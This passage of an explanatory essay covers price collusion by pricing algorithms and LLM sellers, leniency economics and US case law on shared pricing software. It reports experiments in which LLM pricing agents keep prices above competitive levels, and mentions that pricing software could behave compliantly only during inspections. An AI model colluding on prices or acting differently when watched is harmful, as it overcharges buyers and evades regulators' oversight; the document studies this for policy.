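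Luo and colleagues found no evidence of credible threats between the trained programs. They call a threat credible only if it is subgame perfect, which requires that carrying out the penalty be in the punisher's interest. But a program that follows a fixed table will carry out a penalty even at a loss, so its threat can deter cheating without being credible in this sense. Some of their Q-learning programs kept prices high against a rival playing the best possible reply, so something in the programs' responses must have made cooperation worthwhile for the rival.

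### Leaders and undercutters

Most experiments pair a model with copies of itself, but competing firms may well buy software from different suppliers. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) simulated a market with four sellers that used the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with as little reasoning as each model allowed. Lee ran each of 11 combinations 20 times, for 200 periods each time. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table shows eight of the combinations.

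| Sellers | Average price | Share of the extra monopoly profit | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

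The opening prices had a lasting effect. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, both well above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly stayed at the level they had reached. In four of the all-Gemini runs, prices never left 3.00. The models described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each seller earned less than half of what it would have made by competing.

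Retaliation played little part after the first 30 periods. When a rival newly undercut them by a cent or more, the models seldom lowered their prices in the next period: Gemini did so 22 per cent of the time, Claude 18 per cent and DeepSeek 31 per cent. Yet a seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the other three stayed at the monopoly price would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Lee did not test such a large cut, and the models might have reacted more strongly to one. But the evidence suggests that prices stayed high mainly because the sellers stopped experimenting.

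The models that kept prices high did not earn the most. In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, DeepSeek charged 1.79 and Gemini 1.85. This small difference gave each DeepSeek seller 87 per cent of the extra monopoly profit and each Gemini seller 59 per cent. When two models shared a market, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee reports the same order for the market with one seller of each model, but in that market Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

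The effect of mixing models is less certain than the differences between models. Mixed markets as a group were not significantly less collusive than the others. Combinations with Gemini tended to be more collusive than the average of the markets they combined, and combinations of Claude with DeepSeek or GPT tended to be less collusive. But none of the seven differences remains significant in Lee's main test after correcting for seven comparisons. The evidence is strongest for the market with one of each model, where the fall in profit was almost the same in both batches of runs and remains significant in a second test.

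Bichler and colleagues found that prices also depend on how a firm sets up its model. Models playing against copies of themselves kept prices high when they set a new price every period after reading a full list of past prices. Prices moved towards the competitive level when the models instead chose odds for each price every 25 periods, based on a summary of their own profits.

In some mixed pairings, one model set a high price and the other learned to charge a little less. The first model sometimes dropped its price briefly to win some sales, then returned to the maximum. This resembles Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' fixed plan, which also combines very high prices with occasional undercutting.

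### Warnings, damages and new entrants

The simplest remedy is to tell the models not to collude. In the GPT-5-mini runs from *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, this instruction lowered the price for two patient sellers from 2.31 to 1.04. At 1.04 the firms earn about a tenth of the competitive profit, so they would have little reason to give the instruction. An authority would also find it hard to check whether they had.

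*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared a warning with two other remedies, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and both versions of Fish and colleagues' instructions. Without any remedy, average prices were above the competitive level in 76 per cent of runs with the first version and 29 per cent with the second. The warning reduced high prices but did not eliminate them. Deducting expected damages from the sellers' profits brought prices under the first version close to the competitive level. The strongest remedy, a new seller that entered at random and competed actively, pushed prices below the competitive level for a market with such an entrant.

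These results make sense if the models respond to observed profits, because damages and entry change those profits while a warning changes only the instructions. But Garra's baseline had fairly little collusion to remove. About 5 per cent of runs with the first version went above the monopoly price, and none with the second did.

### When a person sets one of the prices

Some firms will still have people setting their prices. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) examines how much difference those people would make. In its model, N sellers start with programs whose strategies form an equilibrium, and the seller with the lowest price takes the whole market. One firm then replaces its program with a person who follows a no-regret rule. The paper calls this a defection, although the person need not intend to break any agreement.

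Suppose ten firms, again with costs of €10, share a profit of €100 a day at the monopoly price of €20, so each earns €10 a day. A firm that defects can't earn more than €10 a day afterwards. If it could, it would already have had a reason to switch, and the programs would not have been in equilibrium.

The defector could have charged €15 every day and earned €50 whenever all nine rivals charged more. Because it has no regret, charging €15 can't have earned more than €10 a day on average, so all nine rivals can have charged more than €15 on at most 20 per cent of days. Likewise, they can all have charged more than €12 on at most half of days. Adding up these limits over every possible price gives an average market price of at most €13.30.

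With the margin at the monopoly price counted as 1, the limit on the average margin is

$$\frac{1+\ln N}{N}.$$

The limit applies if the defector earned no more than the median firm before it defected. Collina and colleagues also construct equilibria that come close to the limit in large markets, so the general result can't be made much stronger.

| Sellers | Highest average price after one defection |
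|---|---|
| 2 | €18.47 |
| 4 | €15.97 |
| 10 | €13.30 |
| 100 | €10.56 |

The programs' defences help bring the price down. To be in equilibrium, the programs must respond to any departure in a way that makes it unprofitable, and they respond the same way to a person who is just looking for a good price.

If several firms defect, the limit no longer depends on what the programs do. With M defectors, the average margin is at most $M/e^{M-1}$ of the monopoly margin. The price can therefore be at most €17.36 with two defectors, €14.06 with three and €11.99 with four, however many other sellers there are. The programs' strategies need only be prepared for one firm leaving at a time, so the limit for two defectors assumes nothing about the programs. This makes it higher than the €13.30 limit for one defector among ten.

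German petrol stations' margins rose only when every station in a small market adopted pricing software. This gives the result little support in markets with two stations, because the theory still allows two sellers 85 per cent of the monopoly margin after a defection. The result fails if programs can tell which firms have defected and change their strategies accordingly, because the price can then stay high in a market of any size.

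### Does it count as collusion?

Many economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers maintain by rewarding cooperation and punishing cheating. Harrington defines it this way, and Calvano and colleagues use the same criterion to separate genuine from spurious collusion. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues object that their two sellers fit neither category, because both are doing as well as they can and neither is making threats. They suggest that the definition may need to be wider.

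Jason Hartline, a computer scientist who has proposed allowing only no-swap-regret pricing programs, disagrees. He told Quanta Magazine in *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* that "collusion is a two-way thing", which each side must be able to refuse, so he does not think a learner facing a fixed plan is colluding. His proposed rule would still prevent the outcome, because the fixed plan has regret. Aaron Roth, one of Collina's co-authors on the fixed-plan result, pointed out in the same article that a seller can have regret just by being "kind of dumb", which has never been illegal.

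Others start from the harm to buyers. Fish and colleagues' definition covers any price above the competitive level that learning programs produce without being designed to. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* argues that high prices hurt consumers whatever reasoning produced them. Bichler and colleagues share the concern about high prices but avoid the word "collusion" because in competition law it generally implies an agreement.

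Lee's GPT sellers charged 2.62 on average, which left buyers worse off than a monopoly would have, but the sellers also earned less than they would have by competing. A definition of collusion based on harm would put this costly mistake in the same category as a cartel. A definition based on threats would exclude it, but would also exclude the fixed plan, even though that plan raises prices for buyers and neither seller has a reason to stop following it.

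Which remedies could work depends on whether threats sustain the high prices. If they do, preventing retaliation can bring prices down, but it would do nothing about a seller that never reacts. If prices are high because sellers have stopped experimenting, one firm trying a lower price may be enough to bring them down, and that firm would profit from the cut.

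## Amnesty for informers: using the incentive condition against the cartel

Where threats keep prices high, a competition authority can try to change what cartel members gain by complying and by cheating. Fines make both less profitable. Amnesty for a member that confesses benefits only the member that cheats. The United States, the European Union and many other jurisdictions now offer it.

### A fine in the incentive condition

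Suppose the two price-setting firms from the first example face a 5 per cent chance each day that an authority catches them and fines each of them €300 for that day's collusion. The expected fine, f, is €15 a day. Suppose also that they go back to colluding after every fine. A firm that cheats still risks the fine that day, because it belonged to the cartel, but not on later days, when the firms compete. It will comply if

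$$\frac{\pi^C-f}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;\pi^D-f+\frac{\delta\,\pi^N}{1-\delta}.$$

With a δ of 0.6, complying is worth 35/0.4, or €87.50, and cheating is worth €85. Without the fine, the figures were €125 and €100. The fine reduces the advantage of complying from €25 to €2.50, but the firms still collude.

If the authority waives the fine for a firm that confesses, a firm that cheats can undercut its rival, report the cartel the same day and keep the full €100. Complying is still worth only €87.50, so the cartel fails. The table shows how large the expected daily fine must be to have this effect.

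| δ | Fine that breaks the cartel without amnesty | With amnesty | Fine that makes collusion unprofitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | €16.67 | €10 | €50 |
| 0.75 | €33.33 | €25 | €50 |
| 0.90 | €44.44 | €40 | €50 |

In *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, a survey of this research, Spagnolo stresses the gap between the last two columns. An authority only has to make betrayal more profitable than collusion for a single member, which takes a smaller fine than making collusion unprofitable for the whole group. But the gap narrows as firms become more patient, and at a δ of 0.9 amnesty alone achieves little.

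Paying the informer can make up the difference. At a δ of 0.9 and the original fine, complying is worth €350 and cheating with amnesty €100, so a reward of more than €250 would break the cartel. The rival's €300 fine would cover it. Spagnolo recommends keeping the reward below the fines that the other members pay, so that firms can't profit by taking turns to inform on one another. In his model, large enough fines and rewards deter every cartel even if the authority never inspects anybody. (He has worked on these schemes for years and admits to strong views about them.)

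The US Department of Justice now runs a rewards programme for individual whistleblowers alongside its amnesty for firms. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the department's Daniel Glad urged companies in September 2026 to claim their place in the amnesty queue before finishing their internal investigations. Firms race for amnesty and individuals race for rewards, and a report made under one programme can change what remains available under the other.

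A small discount on the fine would not tempt anyone to inform. Confessing replaces a 5 per cent chance of paying €300 with the certainty of paying whatever the authority doesn't forgive. A 50 per cent discount still leaves €150 to pay, ten times the expected fine of €15, so in this example the discount has to exceed 95 per cent. The first US programme, from 1978, left the discount to officials' discretion, and very few firms applied. In 1993 the Justice Department made full amnesty automatic for the first firm to report a cartel that nobody was investigating. Applications rose more than tenfold, though penalties were rising too.

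Discounts for firms already under investigation can make collusion easier to sustain, because every member expects to benefit from them. If they halve the expected fine from €15 to €7.50, the δ that the two firms need to sustain collusion falls from 0.59 to 0.54. Motta and Polo identified this risk in *Leniency Programs and Cartel Prosecution*, but found that it tends to be outweighed because confessions make convictions cheaper and more likely, and the authority can spend what it saves on finding other cartels.

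### When the victim can inform too

Amnesty is also available to the firm that was cheated. Suppose δ is 0.4, too low for the two firms to collude, since complying is worth €58 and cheating €85. If a firm that is undercut will report the cartel the next day, the cheat is certain to pay €300, or €120 in today's money. Cheating is then worth minus €35, so the firms can collude. Without amnesty the threat would not be credible, because the victim would also have to pay €300.

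Ellis and Wilson (2001) found this effect in a model of oligopoly, where amnesty deterred some cartels but stabilised the others, which were the most harmful. Spagnolo points out that the cheat knows before anyone else that the cartel is about to end, so it can undercut and confess on the same day. In the example, it would then earn €100, and the victim's threat would come too late.

The threat works better in auctions. Suppose the two builders from earlier, with costs of 80 million yen and a price ceiling of 100 million, will meet only once. They agree that one will win at the ceiling and pay the other 10 million afterwards. The fine for bid rigging is 50 million, and the first to confess gets full amnesty.

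If the designated loser takes the contract, it gains 20 million, but the designated winner reports it and the loser pays 50 million. If the loser takes the contract and confesses first, it gains nothing, because American and European procurement rules require the town to cancel the result and hold the auction again. The designated winner will hand over the 10 million, because otherwise the loser could report it at no cost. The amnesty thus enforces the agreement, so two firms can collude even if they will never deal with each other again.

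Buccirossi and Spagnolo studied the same mechanism in bribery, where each side knows of the other's crime and can threaten to report it if the other cheats. This threat may be one reason cartels keep incriminating documents. In a model by Agisilaou (2013), firms deliberately keep hard evidence to help run the cartel, and are more inclined to do so when amnesty is available.

The rules of an amnesty determine whether it breaks cartels or holds them together. Restricting it to the first informer favours the cheat, who can always confess before the others. For amnesty to break a cartel, the cheat must also be able to keep its gains. If the town let the informer keep the contract, cheating and confessing would earn 20 million, twice as much as complying. In simulations by Chen and Harrington, very generous programmes deterred cartels or lowered their prices, while moderately generous ones could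 stabilise them, because firms then confessed only after somebody had cheated. A large reward removes the danger of stabilising cartels, since a member that would profit by informing on a loyal partner can't credibly promise to stay silent.

### Do cartels become rarer?

A rise in convictions doesn't show whether amnesty works, because it could mean that the authority is catching more cartels or that more cartels are forming. A programme that deterred every cartel would produce no convictions. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, therefore used the timing of discoveries. If a new programme improves detection, discoveries should jump when it begins. If it also deters cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because fewer cartels are left to find. Miller applied a model of this kind to every indictment and information report that the US authorities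 issued over a 20-year period that included the 1993 reform. The results were consistent with better detection and more deterrence.

This is indirect evidence from one reform, and anything else that changed American cartels in the mid-1990s could affect it. A study of the EU's less generous 1996 programme, which Spagnolo also reviews, found that the programme led cartel members to give information but did not increase deterrence.

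Researchers can use laboratory experiments to measure how many cartels amnesty prevents. Hinloopen and Soetevent (2005) had subjects set prices repeatedly, and gave full amnesty to the first to report and half amnesty to the second. Amnesty led to fewer cartels, and those that formed didn't last as long. But convicted groups were as likely to collude again with amnesty as without it. Spagnolo suspects this was because repeat offenders faced no higher fines.

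Subjects also use reporting as a threat. In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues found that fines without amnesty reduced the number of cartels but raised the prices of those that formed. Subjects were willing to report a cheat even though they had to pay a fine themselves. Adding amnesty deterred more cartels but made the remaining cartels more stable. Subjects reported cartels systematically, and prices fell, only when informers received a reward. These results support Spagnolo's case for rewards, as well as both effects of amnesty. An earlier experiment by Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten found no extra deterrence from rewards, but its subjects made their decisions only once and had no chance to learn.

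### Raising prices slowly

Outsiders can also inform on a cartel. In one sample of 49 American price-fixing cases, 13 began with a complaint from a customer or a government agency. A steel maker's complaint started the investigation of the graphite electrode cartel. A cartel therefore has a reason to avoid price changes that make buyers suspicious.

In Harrington's model of this problem, the chance of detection depends mainly on how fast prices change. The cartel raises its price gradually, as the lysine and vitamin producers did, and then either holds it steady or lets it fall a little. It lets the price fall when members are willing to charge a high price briefly but would cheat if the cartel tried to keep it there.

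The type of penalty also matters. In a companion model where no member is tempted to cheat, a fixed fine changes how the price rises but not its final level, because once the price is stable, a lower one would not reduce the risk of detection. By contrast, damages that grow with the overcharge lower the final price, because each extra euro of margin adds to what the cartel would owe if caught.

Suspicion can also help the cartel. Suppose a steady high price carries an expected fine of only €5 a day, but a sudden collapse in prices would attract attention and raise it to €45. At a δ of 0.4, complying is worth €75 and cheating €55, so the two firms collude. If price-fixing were legal, the same firms would cheat, because cheating would be worth €100 and complying €83. The larger fine deters cheating, much as McCutcheon's fines helped colluders by making forgiveness expensive. Amnesty would remove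 this deterrent, since a cheat that confessed would keep the full €100.

### What counts as an agreement

All these penalties depend on a court finding that the firms broke the law, and most competition law forbids agreements rather than high prices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute, covers every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" that restrains trade. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, restated the usual tests for an agreement, such as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme".

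Firms that charge the same high price haven't necessarily agreed to do so. When there are few sellers, fear of retaliation may be enough to keep prices high, and American courts don't treat that as an agreement. They look for further evidence, which lawyers call "plus factors": a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone, or signs of a traditional conspiracy. The first two are often present in a concentrated market even without an agreement.

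The statute doesn't demand the evidence of communication that courts now want. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a case that Chassang and Ortner discuss, the Supreme Court accepted less. A cinema manager had sent several film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients and demanded restrictions on rival cinemas. The distributors complied, and the Court held that it was enough for each to have joined the scheme knowing that the others were invited. *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) made it harder to bring a case, because plaintiffs can now demand internal documents only if their complaint contains facts that make an agreement plausible.

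### The casino hotels

Guests sued several Atlantic City casino hotels and Cendyn, which supplied the hotels' pricing software, Rainmaker. The guests alleged that each hotel continuously fed the software its private prices and occupancy figures, knowing that its competitors did the same. The software recommended room rates, which the hotels accepted 90 per cent of the time. A hotel needed special permission to override a rate, and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it did so.

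The guests also relied on evidence about prices. Between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' occupancy fell by 8 per cent while their room revenue rose by about 22 per cent. A casino hotel has an unusually strong reason to fill its rooms, because guests also gamble. A hotel with more and more empty rooms would normally cut its rates, unless it was confident that the others wouldn't cut theirs.

A district court dismissed the case. The hotels had adopted the software at different times over 14 years and could still set their own prices, and the complaint didn't show that Cendyn had pooled their data. Lawyers call the alleged scheme a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the supplier as the hub and the hotels as the spokes. The judge found no "rim", meaning no agreement among the hotels.

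On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit reversed that decision. It held that the hotels' continued use of the software mattered more than when they had adopted it, and that firms can agree to fix a price even if they don't always charge it. The court could think of no explanation other than collusion for the hotels' failure to cut their rates. That conclusion seems too strong, because a hotel might independently find that it earned more from fewer guests at higher rates. But the court had to take the guests' allegations as true, and decided only that the case could go on.

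The alleged scheme used Cendyn's scores for monitoring, but the opinion describes no price war or other retaliation against a hotel that undercut the rest. The court didn't need to describe any, because an agreement on prices is illegal even if its members have no way to enforce it. The law also allows a threat that keeps prices high, provided nobody agreed to it. Economists who define collusion by its penalties would often classify the same cases differently than the law does.

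The ruling may not settle much. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of similar claims about the same supplier and Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed its software. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels* explains that the complaint lacked facts to suggest the hotels had agreed with one another. The Supreme Court declined to hear that case in April 2026. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, see a potential conflict between the two appeals courts. According to Morrison Foerster, Glad has also pointed out that in a criminal case the government would have to prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

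### Forbidding the punishment itself

Neither ruling would help much against programs that learn on their own to punish price cuts. Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, argues that American law doesn't cover them, because managers who adopt such programs independently, without knowing what the programs will do, have had no meeting of minds.

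Harrington argues that current law requires evidence of communication because courts can see prices but not the strategies behind them, and judges who guessed at a manager's plans would make too many mistakes. A pricing program's strategy, however, is written in its code. He therefore proposes an outright ban on pricing rules that support high prices by rewarding rivals who keep to them and punishing those who don't. Investigators would read the code, or feed the program invented prices and see how it responded.

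He leaves open which rules to ban and whether the tests would be practical. Chassang and Ortner mention Volkswagen, whose cars ran software that reduced emissions during official tests but not on the road. Pricing software could similarly comply only during inspections. A ban on punishment would also miss programs that keep prices high without threats.

The larger objection is that punishment and competition can look the same. Under the grim trigger, the other firm punishes undercutting by starting to compete, and no court would want to forbid that. In *Utah Pie* (1967), the Supreme Court ruled against national bakeries that cut their prices in Salt Lake City after a local maker of frozen pies entered the market. The dissenting judges thought the decision would harm competition, and many economists and lawyers came to agree. If firms risk a lawsuit whenever they answer a rival's price cut,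 some will leave their prices alone, and their customers will pay more.

Shared software raises a similar worry. The International Center for Law & Economics asked the Third Circuit whether petrol stations would break the law by using the same pricing formulas in a spreadsheet. The court accepted the concern but thought the hotels' case was different, because the guests alleged that the software combined competitors' private data and that each hotel knew the others wouldn't undercut it. This distinction protects a firm that buys a popular program and uses only its own data and public prices, but it also doesn't cover the petrol stations in Perth, which needed only public prices to coordinate.

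Testing the program itself, as Harrington proposes, could distinguish collusion from competition more precisely. Suppose a program always charges a cent less than its cheapest rival, as long as it covers its costs. It responds to every price cut with another, so a test for retaliation alone would classify it as collusive, even though two such programs would drive the price down to cost. To establish collusion, the test would also have to show that the program keeps its price high while its rival does, even though it could earn more that day by undercutting.
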